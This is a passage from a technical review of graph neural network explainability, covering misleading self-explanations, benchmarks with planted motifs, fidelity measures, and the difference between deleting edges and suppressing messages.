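Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them*, illustrate this with a simple task. Each graph contains red and blue nodes connected at random, plus one green and one violet node with no connections. The network has to decide whether there are more blue nodes than red ones. Since every graph contains one green and one violet node, these two say nothing about the answer. The following network is nevertheless always right:

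| What the extractor finds | Node it selects | What the classifier answers |
|---|---|---|
| At least as many red nodes as blue | Green | Not more blue |
| More blue nodes than red | Violet | More blue |

The extractor counted the red and blue nodes, but the explanation shows the violet node and none of the red or blue ones, so a user would wrongly conclude that violet has something to do with the answer. The explanation is accurate for the classifier, which used only the violet node, but not for the network as a whole. Swapping green and violet throughout gives another perfect network with the opposite explanations.

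Azzolin and colleagues prove that minimizing the training loss may not rule out such solutions. They define an anchor set, which contains one node for each class, all of them present in every graph. An extractor can select the anchor node assigned to the correct class, and the classifier can predict the class from that node, which gives the network the lowest possible expected loss. The theorem assumes that the graph fully determines its class, that the extractor gives only the two extreme scores, and that it always selects at least one node. It covers GSAT and four other self-explaining networks.

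The proof for GSAT is short. It uses a version that scores nodes, where "extreme" means r or 1. Every prediction is correct and fully confident, so the cross-entropy is zero. All nodes except the selected one have a probability of r and add nothing to the loss. The selected node adds log(1/r), or 0.36 when r is 0.7, which is the minimum because at least one node has to be selected. A true explanation consisting of a five-node house would add five times as much. A second theorem extends this to larger subgraphs and shows that the loss never favours a true pattern that is at least as large as the subgraphs that encode the class.

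Miao and colleagues prove that if each class corresponds to exactly one pattern, selecting that pattern maximises GSAT's objective. This doesn't rule out other selections that score equally well. An anchor node chosen according to the class carries as much information about the class and as little about the rest of the graph, so selecting it also maximises the objective.

Forecasting models seem vulnerable too. Azzolin and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when a network classifies single nodes, but they did not study forecasts. In a road network, every input contains the same links, so the model could use its choice of link as a code whatever the readings are. With soft scores, a single score could in principle encode the forecast, for example 0.68 for 68 km/h.

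### What ordinary training produced

The theorems show that misleading explanations can be optimal, but training might still produce better ones. Azzolin and colleagues therefore trained GSAT, DIR and a third network, SMGNN, without steering them towards any particular explanation. SMGNN penalises the average score and pushes each score towards 0 or 1, much like GNNExplainer's two penalties. The accuracies below are averages over several runs, and the descriptions summarise examples the researchers inspected.

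| Task | Network | Accuracy | What the explanations contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | SMGNN | 98.9% | Green and violet nodes for one class, nothing for the other |
| Red or blue | DIR | 98.0% | The violet node for one class, usually one blue node for the other |
| Red or blue | GSAT | 100% | Usually one red or one blue node |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | Background pixels |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | The whole digit and some background |
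| Sentiment of short texts | DIR | 82.5% | Punctuation and very common words |
| Sentiment of short texts | SMGNN | 83.0% | Emotional words |
| Sentiment of short texts | GSAT | 84.0% | The whole text |
| Molecules that cause mutations | GSAT | 80.6% | Single atoms that say little about the class |
| Molecules that cause mutations | SMGNN | 77.9% | Single atoms that say little about the class |

High accuracy is part of the evidence against these explanations. A comma does not indicate the sentiment of a text, so a network that is right 82.5% of the time must have used something else. The first row shows that even an empty explanation can encode a class, as long as it always stands for the same one.

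The evidence for the digits is less direct, because background pixels can trace a digit's outline. However, SMGNN's scores ranked the correct pixels slightly below chance, and a test covered in a later section rejected almost all of these explanations.

Neither architecture is reliable or unreliable in general. GSAT found the right region on the digits where SMGNN did not, while SMGNN picked out the emotional words in the texts. GSAT highlighted every word in the texts, which is sound in the narrow sense that it leaves nothing out, but doesn't show a user which words mattered. Its explanation for the red and blue nodes was incomplete and more misleading. A single blue node looks like a sensible explanation for "more blue", but the network must have taken many nodes into account.

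Some of the conditions made failure more likely. Azzolin and colleagues chose settings that encourage small explanations, and they reduced DIR's share from 50% to 1% for the coloured nodes and from 60% to 10% for the texts. They also added an isolated comma and full stop to every text, so those graphs had an anchor by design. Their networks also add up information from the whole graph in every layer. Without this step, the state of an isolated green node could not depend on the number of red nodes, so its score could not encode the answer. The digits are the most worrying case because the researchers did not have to add the background.

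A network can also be made to give explanations chosen in advance, at little cost in accuracy, as Azzolin and colleagues showed.

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, found limitations in several self-explaining networks and in the measures of their faithfulness. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, examined ProtGNN and PGIB, which learn typical patterns (prototypes) for each class. If a prototype explains a class, masking it should change the network's predictions for that class. They report that neither network's prototypes passed this test as explanations of a whole class, though they were also introducing a competing method.

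The remedies proposed so far only reduce the problem. One is to train a second classifier on the unselected part, to make the extractor less likely to leave useful information there. DIR includes such a classifier but still selected punctuation. Another is to use one GNN for both the extractor and the classifier, as GSAT does, but GSAT still selected uninformative atoms.

Restricting the extractor's input would address the cause more directly. If the extractor had to score each coloured node without any information about the others, its scores could not depend on which colour was more common, and so could not encode the answer. But it would also be unable to detect patterns that span several nodes, such as a nitro group or a traffic jam spreading along a road.

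## Testing explainers on tasks with a known answer

Some scores in earlier sections, such as GSAT's 98.7 for finding a house or a cycle, come from tasks whose designers decided in advance which edges a correct explanation contains. These scores measure how well an explainer finds those edges. They measure faithfulness only if the network also uses those edges, and a network can often reach the right answer in another way.

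### Planting a pattern

Ying and colleagues introduced the standard way to build tasks with a known answer along with GNNExplainer. They generated a random graph, attached copies of a small pattern (a motif) to random nodes, and trained a network on classes that depend on the motif. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey* describes the resulting datasets. BA-Shapes starts from a Barabási–Albert graph, which grows by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones. Its motif is a house with five nodes and six edges, a square with a triangular roof. The network sorts nodes into four classes, one for the base graph and three for positions in a house. BA-Community contains two BA-Shapes graphs and has eight classes, because the same position counts as a different class in each graph. Tree-Cycles attaches six-node cycles to a binary tree, and the network predicts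 whether a node belongs to a cycle.

BA-2Motifs applies the recipe to whole graphs. Each graph contains either a house or a five-node cycle, and the network predicts which one.

For molecules, the annotation comes from chemistry. The usual dataset is MUTAG, where the network predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) accept a carbon ring with an NO₂ or NH₂ group as a correct explanation.

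### Scoring an edge ranking

Suppose a graph has eight edges, three of which form the motif. An explainer gives the motif edges scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and gives the other five edges scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

The most common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random motif edge scores higher than a random edge from outside the motif, with ties counting as half. There are 15 such pairs here, and the motif edge scores higher in 12 of them, so the AUC is 0.80. A random ranking gets 0.5 on average.

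Measuring overlap requires first turning the ranking into a subgraph, here the three edges with the highest scores. Two of them are motif edges, so the precision is 2/3. The Jaccard index is the number of edges in both the explanation and the annotation divided by the number in at least one of them, which is 2/4, or 0.50.

| Measure | 8 edges | 100 edges, with the 92 new ones scored 0 |
|---|---|---|
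| AUC | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Precision of the top three | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Jaccard index of the top three | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The AUC rises to almost 1 when the graph has many edges that any explainer would rank low, such as edges far from the motif. The overlap measures don't have this problem, but they depend on how many edges the user keeps. The *Experimental Survey* notes that most researchers keep as many edges as the annotation contains, which gives the explainer information that nobody has for a real graph. Agarwal and colleagues keep the top 25% instead. If 6 of a graph's 100 edges belong to the motif, even a perfect ranking gets a Jaccard index of only 6/25, or 0.24.

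A prediction may have several valid explanations. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compare an explainer's output with each valid explanation and use the highest Jaccard index as the score. If a molecule has both an NO₂ and an NH₂ group, an explainer can get a perfect score by finding either one.

None of these measures checks whether a score has the right size or sign. The annotation for the three-sensor forecaster would mark all three edges as relevant, although their contributions differ in size and C's is negative.

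### When the network uses something else

The *Experimental Survey* counts agreement with an annotation as a measure of plausibility, because the annotation reflects what people expect the explanation to be. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) describes several pitfalls of treating the annotation as the correct explanation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises these pitfalls.

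One pitfall is the bias term, a constant that a network adds to its output. A network can separate houses from cycles by using this constant to make "house" the default output and detecting only cycles. The edges of the house then have no effect on that output. A faithful explainer would score every edge in such a graph zero, so its AUC would be 0.5, the same as for guessing.

Redundant evidence causes a similar error. If three of a house's six edges are enough for the network to recognise it, a faithful explainer gives those three a high score and every other edge in the graph zero. Its AUC is 0.75 and its Jaccard index is 0.5. An explainer that highlights the whole house gets 1 on both measures, although the network does not need half of those edges.

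Some tasks also have a trivial solution. A node inside a house has mostly house edges around it, so an explainer can do well by returning the nearest edges. Personalised PageRank does roughly this. It simulates a random walk that keeps returning to the target node and scores other nodes by how often the walk visits them, without running the GNN. Amara and colleagues found in *GraphFramEx* that Personalised PageRank performed best on the synthetic benchmarks, ahead of methods designed to explain GNNs. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore not evidence that an explainer has extracted anything from the GNN.

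The network may also have failed to learn the task, in which case there is no reason to expect its predictions to depend on the motif. *GraphFramEx* lists the accuracy of the networks used in earlier evaluations, and those used to evaluate one explainer, Zorro, had accuracies of only 0.48 to 0.79.

Khan and Mobaraki (2023) list a misaligned architecture as a separate pitfall. Some architectures have to process parts of the graph that are not in the annotation. In a GCN, for example, the edge that joins a house to the base graph raises the degree of a house node, which changes the coefficients on the edges inside the house. An explainer that gives this edge a high score may be correct about the GCN, but the test counts it as an error.

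These pitfalls can lower the scores of faithful explainers and raise the scores of explainers that favour compact patterns near the target.

### Tasks that rule out alternatives

Faber and colleagues nevertheless recommend synthetic tasks with known answers, because they consider the alternative worse. Tests without an annotation, which remove the explanation and measure the change in the output, overlook redundant evidence, as occlusion does in the first alarm model. (The next section covers these tests and the problem of unfamiliar graphs that they create.)

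*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* introduces three benchmarks designed to avoid these pitfalls. Two are the infection-distance and negative-evidence tasks from earlier sections, and the third uses graphs with communities. In the negative-evidence task, for example, a network has to compare the numbers of red and blue neighbours, so it can't treat one colour as the default answer and ignore it. The paper's code repeats each experiment ten times by default, so the results depend less on a single trained network.

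*GraphFramEx* tested saliency, occlusion, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, which fits a simpler probabilistic model to the network's responses to altered graphs. The networks' accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 1.00. Chaszczewicz reports that no explainer did well on all three benchmarks.

Agarwal and colleagues built GraphXAI, a library of datasets, explainers and measures, to address the pitfalls. Its generator, ShapeGGen, builds many small subgraphs, each from a motif and nodes added by preferential attachment, and then connects them. The base dataset has 1,200 subgraphs of about 11 nodes each. A node's class depends on whether its direct neighbours include nodes from one or two house-shaped motifs. Users can vary the size of the motif, how many node features carry information, and whether connected nodes tend to be similar.

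Agarwal and colleagues state that ShapeGGen's annotations avoid the known pitfalls, but the design doesn't seem to guarantee this. A network could estimate the number of nearby houses and predict "two" if the estimate exceeds 1.5 and "one" otherwise. For a node with one house nearby, that house raises the estimate towards two, so it is evidence against the prediction of "one". An explainer that keeps only evidence for the predicted class, as GNNExplainer does, would leave the house out and score lower as a result. The annotations also mark the houses within three steps of a node, although the node's class depends only on those that include a direct neighbour.

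In a comparison of eight explainers on ShapeGGen graphs and three molecular datasets, SubgraphX performed best on average on the ShapeGGen graphs. Its explanations there were 146% more accurate than those of the other methods. GradCAM, a gradient-based method, was second in accuracy.

They also measured unfaithfulness by keeping only the highest-scoring part of the input and comparing the network's class probabilities with the original ones. The measure is 0 if the probabilities are the same and approaches 1 as they diverge. Averaged over all eight explainers, it was 0.75 for houses and about 60% lower for triangles. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that explainers fail on larger motifs. But the two datasets also differed slightly in subgraph size and in how clearly the node features separated the classes, so motif size may not account for the whole gap.

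Explanations were also 56% more faithful when connected nodes had similar features than when they had dissimilar ones. Neighbouring traffic sensors usually have similar readings, but the readings can differ sharply at the edge of a jam, where an explanation would be most useful.

### Rankings that change with the test

Comparisons from this period disagree about which explainer is best. Chaszczewicz collects their results, some of which come from tests without an annotation.

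| Comparison | Data | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | ShapeGGen graphs | SubgraphX |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Three molecular datasets with annotations | Gradient-based methods |
| Amara and colleagues | Planted motifs | Simple baselines such as PageRank, in almost all cases |
| Amara and colleagues | Ten real datasets without annotations | Plain gradients |
| Yuan and colleagues | Other real datasets without annotations | SubgraphX |

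Amara and colleagues also drew up a decision tree that recommends an explainer based on the user's needs. When they tried it on a new dataset, the best explainer was one the tree did not recommend for any purpose. The differences in the table are hard to attribute to a single cause, since the studies used different networks, datasets, measures and sets of explainers.

The network's architecture is one likely cause. Longa and colleagues (2022) compared explainers on several architectures, using synthetic datasets that follow the advice of Faber and colleagues. Chaszczewicz reports that the best method changed from dataset to dataset, and that explainers that worked well for some architectures failed for others. GINs were much harder to explain than GCNs, according to He and colleagues. Most earlier evaluations had used only GCNs, so their results may have been too optimistic.

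It is less clear why explainers score lower on GINs. They may fail to recover what a GIN uses, or the GIN may use something other than the annotated motif, and either could lower the score against the annotation. To tell which, a researcher would have to find out what each network responds to without relying on the explainers, for example by altering the motif and the rest of the graph in turn.

Few studies allow even a rough comparison of this kind. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) lists 19 earlier works on GNN explanations. Eleven of them compare explanations with known answers, but only two of those, Zorro and the study by Longa and colleagues, also compare different models.

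Newer benchmarks mostly aim for more realistic known answers. Tortorella (2025) starts from real molecular datasets and searches for motifs that distinguish the classes. The search uses the Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm, which repeatedly gives each node a new label based on its old label and those of its neighbours. Ordinary message-passing networks can distinguish the same patterns as the algorithm, so they should be able to learn the motifs. The resulting suite, OpenGraphXAI, contains 15 datasets, and its code can generate more than 2,000 others. Tortorella used it to compare several popular explainers and found that a large collection of datasets is critical for reaching significant conclusions. Earlier rankings rest on a handful of datasets, so many of them may partly reflect the choice of data.

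A network that can learn a motif may still have learned a different one, so Tortorella calls the motifs "proxy" explanations. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) instead combines real molecules with various tasks whose labels have known reasons. It also found limitations in existing explainers, so their weaknesses appear on real molecules as well as artificial graphs.

### When a known answer is a valid test

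*BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark, notes that it is not always clear whether a model used the annotated answer. But if only the annotated part of the input contains information about the class, a network that is much more accurate than chance must have used at least some of it. The red and blue nodes in Azzolin and colleagues' experiments meet this condition, so the explanations that showed only a violet node were clearly wrong.

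For a score against the annotation to measure faithfulness, the network should also need all of the annotated part, not just half, to predict correctly. Each class should have its own evidence, and simple baselines such as PageRank should fail to find the annotated part. BA-2Motifs meets few of these conditions, since a network can learn to recognise one motif and predict the other class whenever that motif is absent.

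Known answers can also be used to check other tests of explainers. In *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning*, Tan and colleagues (2022) scored explainers both on agreement with annotations and on necessity and sufficiency, which need no annotation. The two kinds of score ranked explainers similarly on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules. They conclude that necessity and sufficiency scores can replace annotation-based scores where no annotation exists. Three datasets are limited evidence for this, especially since two have planted motifs.

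An explainer that passes a valid test has shown that it can recover what one type of network used for one type of pattern. Such tests are useful mainly for ruling methods out, because an explainer that misses the only possible evidence in a simple graph deserves little trust in a complicated one. Success is a less reliable guide to performance on other tasks. He and colleagues point out that some methods do well on synthetic datasets but are brittle on real data.

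A designer could easily build a valid test for a forecaster by making each reading at V equal the previous reading at B plus a little noise, while A and C vary independently. A forecaster whose error is close to the noise must be using B, so an explainer should rank the edge from B first. To test the scores as well as the ranking, the designer could make V depend on all three sensors with known weights and compare each score with the true contribution. On a real road, A, B and C often record the same jam, so an accurate forecaster could be using any of them.

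## Testing explanations by deleting edges

Most real graphs have no known correct explanation, so researchers usually test an explanation on the network itself. They delete the edges that the explanation marks as important, or all the other edges, and measure how much the output changes. The result depends partly on how the network responds to incomplete graphs and partly on what "deleting" an edge means.

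### Fidelity, sparsity and a combined score

Let f be the probability that the network gives to its original predicted class, G the full graph and S the explanation subgraph. In the usual convention, which Yuan and colleagues set out and the numbers below follow,

Fid+ = f(G) − f(G without S)

Fid− = f(G) − f(S alone)

Fid+, or deletion fidelity, tests whether the explanation is necessary, so a high value is good. Fid− tests whether it is sufficient, so a low value is good. Researchers average both over many graphs. A coarser version records only whether the predicted class changes.

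Some papers use the labels differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) computes Fidelity+ by starting from an empty input and adding the highest-scoring features, and Fidelity− by removing edges, which swaps the two definitions. Proszewska and Siddharth describe fidelity+ as "also called sufficiency". Anyone comparing results from two papers therefore has to check the formulas as well as the names.

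*Zorro* (2021) points out that the complete input, offered as its own explanation, gets the maximum Fid+. It also gets a perfect Fid− of zero. Researchers therefore also report sparsity, the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out, and compare explainers at equal sparsity. Proszewska and Siddharth exclude sparsity from their framework because it rewards short explanations, even those that omit something the network needs.

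The characterisation score combines the two fidelities. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as a weighted harmonic mean, and with equal weights it is

2 · Fid+ · (1 − Fid−) / (Fid+ + 1 − Fid−)

Suppose a network predicts congestion with probability 0.90. The probability falls to 0.30 when the explanation's edges are deleted, and to 0.80 when only those edges are kept. Fid+ is then 0.60, Fid− is 0.10 and the characterisation score is 0.72. The score is the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an explanation needs both a high Fid+ and a low Fid− to score well.

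The characterisation score can hide whether an explanation fails on necessity or sufficiency. For example, suppose the explanation for each of the two alarm models from earlier contains only message a. If either message is enough, Fid+ and Fid− are both 0, because the explanation is sufficient but not necessary. If both messages are necessary, Fid+ and Fid− are both 1, because the explanation is necessary but not sufficient. The score is zero in both cases, so the two fidelities are worth reporting separately.

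### Graphs the network has never seen

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) objects that both scores assume the network can make sensible predictions for the pieces left after edges are deleted. In the MUTAG molecules, for example, a nitro group has only two edges, and a network trained on whole molecules has never processed anything like it. If the prediction changes when only the nitro group is kept, the explanation may have left out something important, or the network may be responding arbitrarily to a graph unlike its training data.

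In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) took toxic molecules from MUTAG and kept only the fragments that the explanations selected. The network's internal vectors for these fragments lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and the network classified the fragments as non-toxic.

Amara and colleagues also scored three reference rankings whose quality they knew in advance: the annotated correct edges, the same annotation inverted, and random scores. Their measure was a form of Fid−, rescaled so that 1 is best. The correct edges scored only about 0.5 on every annotated dataset but one. On a dataset of handwritten digits the inverted annotation came first by a wide margin, and on BA-2Motifs random scores did. The measure may be at fault, or the annotations may not describe what the networks use, as the previous section explained for BA-2Motifs. Amara and colleagues accept that fidelity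 alone cannot distinguish between these two causes.

The same problem is harder to see in forecasters. If the three-sensor forecaster uses raw speeds, suppressing B's message has the same effect as a reading of 0 km/h at B, and the forecast falls from 68 to 44 km/h. If it uses standardised readings, suppressing the message has the same effect as a reading of 60 km/h, B's average speed, and the forecast falls only to 62 km/h. A reading of 60 km/h is ordinary for the network, but a reading of 0 km/h may never have occurred in training.

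### Partial deletion, fine-tuning and retraining

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, robust fidelity, deletes only a random part of the edges and averages the results over many draws. It deletes edges from the explanation to test necessity and from the rest of the graph to test sufficiency. Deleting only some of the edges keeps the altered graphs closer to the originals. They chose this over retraining because an evaluator can often query a network but not retrain it, and because the test result should not depend on the random start of another training run.

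Partial deletion measures how much the output drops, on average, when part of the explanation is missing. In both alarm models, Fid+ is 1 when the explanation contains both messages. Suppose instead that each message is deleted independently with probability 0.3. If either message is enough to trigger the alarm, the alarm fails only when both are deleted, so the average drop is 0.09. If both are necessary, losing either one stops the alarm, so the average drop is 0.51. Robust fidelity can therefore distinguish redundant messages from mutually dependent ones, which ordinary Fid+ cannot, but a low value no longer means that the explanation as a whole is unimportant.

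*F-Fidelity* (2024) adds fine-tuning, in which a copy of the network is trained a little further so that it learns to handle inputs with random parts missing. The evaluator then tests the copy with random partial deletions. Because the score describes the copy, a good score doesn't carry over to the original network if fine-tuning has taught the copy to rely on other edges.

Researchers have mostly validated such tests by degrading explanations step by step and checking whether the scores rank the degraded versions in the known order, or by comparing the scores with annotations. Azzolin and colleagues note in their 2026 work on self-explaining networks that neither check shows whether a test can reject an explanation known to be wrong.

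GInX-Eval goes furthest from the original network. It deletes the top 10% of an explainer's edges from every training and test graph, fine-tunes the network on the reduced training graphs, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. It then repeats this with 20%, 30% and so on. The score at each level t is

GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after removing the top share t

A second score, EdgeRank, shows whether the explainer put the informative edges first:

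EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) · [ GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t) ], for t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8

If accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.5 as soon as the top 10% of edges are deleted, that fall adds 0.40 to EdgeRank. The same fall between 80% and 90% deletion adds only 0.08.

On six graph classification datasets, Amara and colleagues found that most explainers, including the gradient-based ones, did no better than random scores. GNNExplainer, PGMExplainer and most of the methods that learn to generate explanations did better than gradients and occlusion. This contradicts the comparisons described earlier in which plain gradients did well.

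The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because retraining tests whether the deleted edges carry information that a network cannot get elsewhere. Suppose that A, B and C all record the same jam and a forecaster relies entirely on B. An explainer that identifies B is right about the forecaster. But after B's edge is deleted, the retrained forecaster can learn to use A and C, so its accuracy hardly falls and the explainer scores badly. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that correlated edges can delay the loss of accuracy until the last of them is deleted. Deletions can also leak the class label. If an explainer marks different kinds of edges for different classes, a retrained network can learn to infer the class from the pattern of missing edges.

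GInX-Eval is therefore more useful for checking whether annotated edges are informative than for finding out what a particular network did. Amara and colleagues recommend it for checking annotated edges. Because retraining takes a lot of compute, they don't propose it as a routine measure.

### What it means to remove an edge

None of these replies settles what happens to the remaining edges. Amara and colleagues compared taking edges out of the graph with leaving them in at a weight of zero. The three highest-ranked explainers differed between the two methods on every dataset except one. Published definitions often don't fully specify how edges are removed. *FlowX* (2022), for example, sets the masked parts to zero when it computes Fidelity+, but the effect depends on whether this happens before or after a GCN computes node degrees.

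Structural deletion of an edge recomputes the coefficients on the other edges, while message suppression leaves them unchanged. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two give identical outputs if the output depends only on the final node states and every layer meets two conditions. First, adding a zero message must not change the aggregate, which holds for a sum but not for a mean. Second, the coefficient on an edge must not depend on which other edges exist.

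They tried every possible set of edge removals on a small graph with untrained networks to see how far the outputs can diverge. The gaps below are differences in the logit, a class's raw score before the network converts it to a probability. GATv2 is a later version of GAT, and GraphSAGE is another message-passing architecture.

| Layer | Zero messages have no effect | Coefficients ignore other edges | Largest gap |
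|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, sum | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| GraphSAGE, sum | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| GCN | Yes | No | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | Yes | No | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE, mean | No | Yes | 0.410 |

The conditions guarantee agreement but are not required for it. A mean whose coefficients equal the number of incoming edges breaks both conditions, but the violations cancel out. None of the networks in the experiments is of this kind.

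The three-sensor forecaster breaks the second condition if it rescales its weights to sum to one. Each change below is the intact forecast of 0.80 minus the altered forecast.

| Edge removed | Forecast after suppression | Change | Forecast after deletion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.25 | −0.45 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.90 | −0.10 | 1.00 | −0.20 |

Deleting A's edge raises the forecast, even though suppressing A's message lowers it. The deletion increases B's share from 0.3 to 0.75 and C's from 0.1 to 0.25, so B now contributes 1.50 and C −0.25. Both interventions remove A's message, so their results differ only because of what B and C contribute. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that, in the first layer of a network that sums its messages, the difference between the two interventions always comes entirely from the remaining messages.

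As with the edge gradients earlier, the choice between them depends on the purpose. Suppression measures A's contribution to this forecast, while deletion tests the link itself. Someone deciding whether the road graph should contain that link should preferably also retrain the forecaster, because it would learn different weights without the link.

### Crossing the explainer with the test

An explainer also removes or weakens edges to compute its scores, so the choice of intervention arises in both the explainer and the test. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore build one ranking with each intervention and test each ranking with both. In the sensor example, suppose that the explainer removes one edge at a time and ranks the edges by how much the forecast drops, and that the test removes the top two edges together.

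| Ranking built by | Top two edges | Drop under suppression | Drop under deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | B, A | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Deletion | B, C | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Two contrasts summarise such a table. C_M is the advantage of the suppression ranking when the test also uses suppression, here 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. C_S is the advantage of the deletion ranking when the test also uses deletion, here 0.30 − 1.80 = −1.50. Their sum D, the interaction, is −1.10. If D is zero, the difference in fidelity between the two rankings is the same under both tests. If both contrasts are positive, each ranking outperforms the other under the intervention used to build it.

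In this example, the deletion ranking does worse on both tests. It ranks A last because deleting A alone raises the forecast. But if B has already been deleted, deleting A leaves only C, and the forecast drops to −1.0.

The real experiments used integrated gradients, which weakens all the edges together, in the two versions described earlier (with the gate before or after the normalisation). Di Mauro and colleagues trained GIN, GCN and GATv2 networks with two to five layers on nine graph classification datasets, using ten random seeds for each depth, and explained up to 50 test graphs per network. They removed between 10% and 50% of the edges in rank order and measured the area under the logit-drop curve. Each combination of dataset and architecture forms one cell.

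The nine GIN cells served as controls because the theory predicts no difference for them, and the largest difference was below 0.00001. Of the remaining cells, those for the toxicity dataset Tox21 were excluded because the networks had barely learned the task. That left eight GCN and three GATv2 cells.

The interaction was positive in 10 of these 11 cells, and in nine of those 10 each ranking did better under its own intervention. In the tenth, a GCN on an artificial task about the distance between two houses, the suppression ranking did better under both tests. The one cell without a clear interaction was a GCN on BA-2Motifs. Its average interaction was −0.263 (95% interval −0.561 to 0.064), but the value fell from +0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four.

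A benchmark that uses a single intervention can therefore favour an explainer just because it was built with the same intervention. Other choices also affect the result. The interaction was again positive in ten cells when measured on the class probability, though not the same ten, and in nine when measured on the margin between the predicted class and the others. Networks process an undirected edge as two messages, one in each direction, and the main analysis ranks and removes these separately. When Di Mauro and colleagues treated each pair as a single edge, the interaction was positive in all 11 cells.

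The results for GNNExplainer were less consistent. The same ranking scored differently under the two tests in seven of the 11 cells, but each version of the mask did better under its own intervention in only four. Di Mauro and colleagues call this part exploratory because restarts of GNNExplainer often disagreed (see the next section). When they deleted equal numbers of edges, GNNExplainer's choices reversed more predictions than SubgraphX's in seven of the nine cells they completed, whereas Yuan and colleagues had found SubgraphX far ahead in their own removal test. Di Mauro and colleagues don't read this as an overall ranking, since the two methods are designed to find different things.

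All nine datasets concern whole graphs, and the GATv2 results come only from molecules, so the size of the effect in a forecaster is unknown. The mechanism is present in DCRNN, though, because it divides its edge weights by the degree. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting the intervention, the output, the target class and the unit of removal with every fidelity score, and testing both interventions when the question doesn't determine which one to use.

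### Scores that cannot stand in for one another

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, put most existing faithfulness measures into one form. Each measure averages the change in the network's output over altered graphs drawn from some distribution. Sufficiency scores alter everything outside the explanation, and necessity scores alter the explanation. The measures differ in which alterations they allow and how they calculate the change. They prove that, for some networks and graphs, changing the distribution can shift a score across its entire range, so an explanation can get the best possible result on one sufficiency score and the worst on another.

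In practice the shifts were smaller. Three networks that select their own explanations were scored in two ways, one using only random deletions and the other also replacing the rest of the graph with that of another graph. On data like the training data, LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78 with replacements, compared with 82 and 84 without them. With standard deviations of one to three points, these gaps are weak evidence that either network is better, but the change in order suggests that a published ranking this close could depend on the measure.

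A more serious defect of the necessity scores is that they do not change when irrelevant edges are added to an explanation. Azzolin and colleagues prove this in general for Fid+ and its robust version. For example, if sensors are connected in a line, the second is the only other sensor that can affect a one-layer model's forecast for the first. An explanation containing just the link between them gets the same Fid+ as one containing the entire line, because deleting either cuts off the first sensor. Random deletion does not help, because the link that matters is deleted with the same probability however many irrelevant links the explanation includes.

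The correction deletes the same number of edges from every explanation. If that number is one, the edge that matters is always deleted when it is the only edge in the explanation, but only one time in ten when there are nine others. The number is based on the average size of the graphs in the dataset, because basing it on the individual explanation or graph would bring back a similar distortion. Expanding GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% slightly improved their robust Fid+ score, from 18 to 21, despite the bloat. The corrected score fell from 54 to 34.

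Perfect faithfulness is also a poor target. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. Some networks, such as suitably trained GINs, can give different outputs for any two neighbourhoods that differ. For such a network, the only strictly faithful explanation of a node's prediction is the whole neighbourhood that the layers can reach, and the only one for a whole-graph prediction is the whole graph. Anyone could write down either explanation without looking at the trained weights, so neither shows what the network learned. Making an explanation small enough to be useful means losing some faithfulness, and the user has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

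### Explanations that a test ought to reject

Azzolin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from explanations known to be wrong. They trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN to predict accurately while presenting explanations chosen in advance, such as a violet node, background pixels or punctuation. The class cannot be inferred from any of these alone, so a good test should reject nearly all of them. A sufficiency test rejects an explanation if any of 50 alterations to the rest of the graph changes the prediction. A necessity test rejects it if any of 50 alterations to the explanation leaves the prediction unchanged.

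The table gives the percentage rejected, as a range over the three networks. A blank means that the explanations contained no edges to delete.

| Test | Red or blue nodes | Digits | Molecules | Short texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Robust Fid− | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Robust Fid+ | | 61–75 | 61–65 | |
| Necessity with a fixed number of deletions | | 44–55 | 53–57 | |
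| Replacing the rest of the graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Counterfactual fidelity, which alters edges by their scores | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

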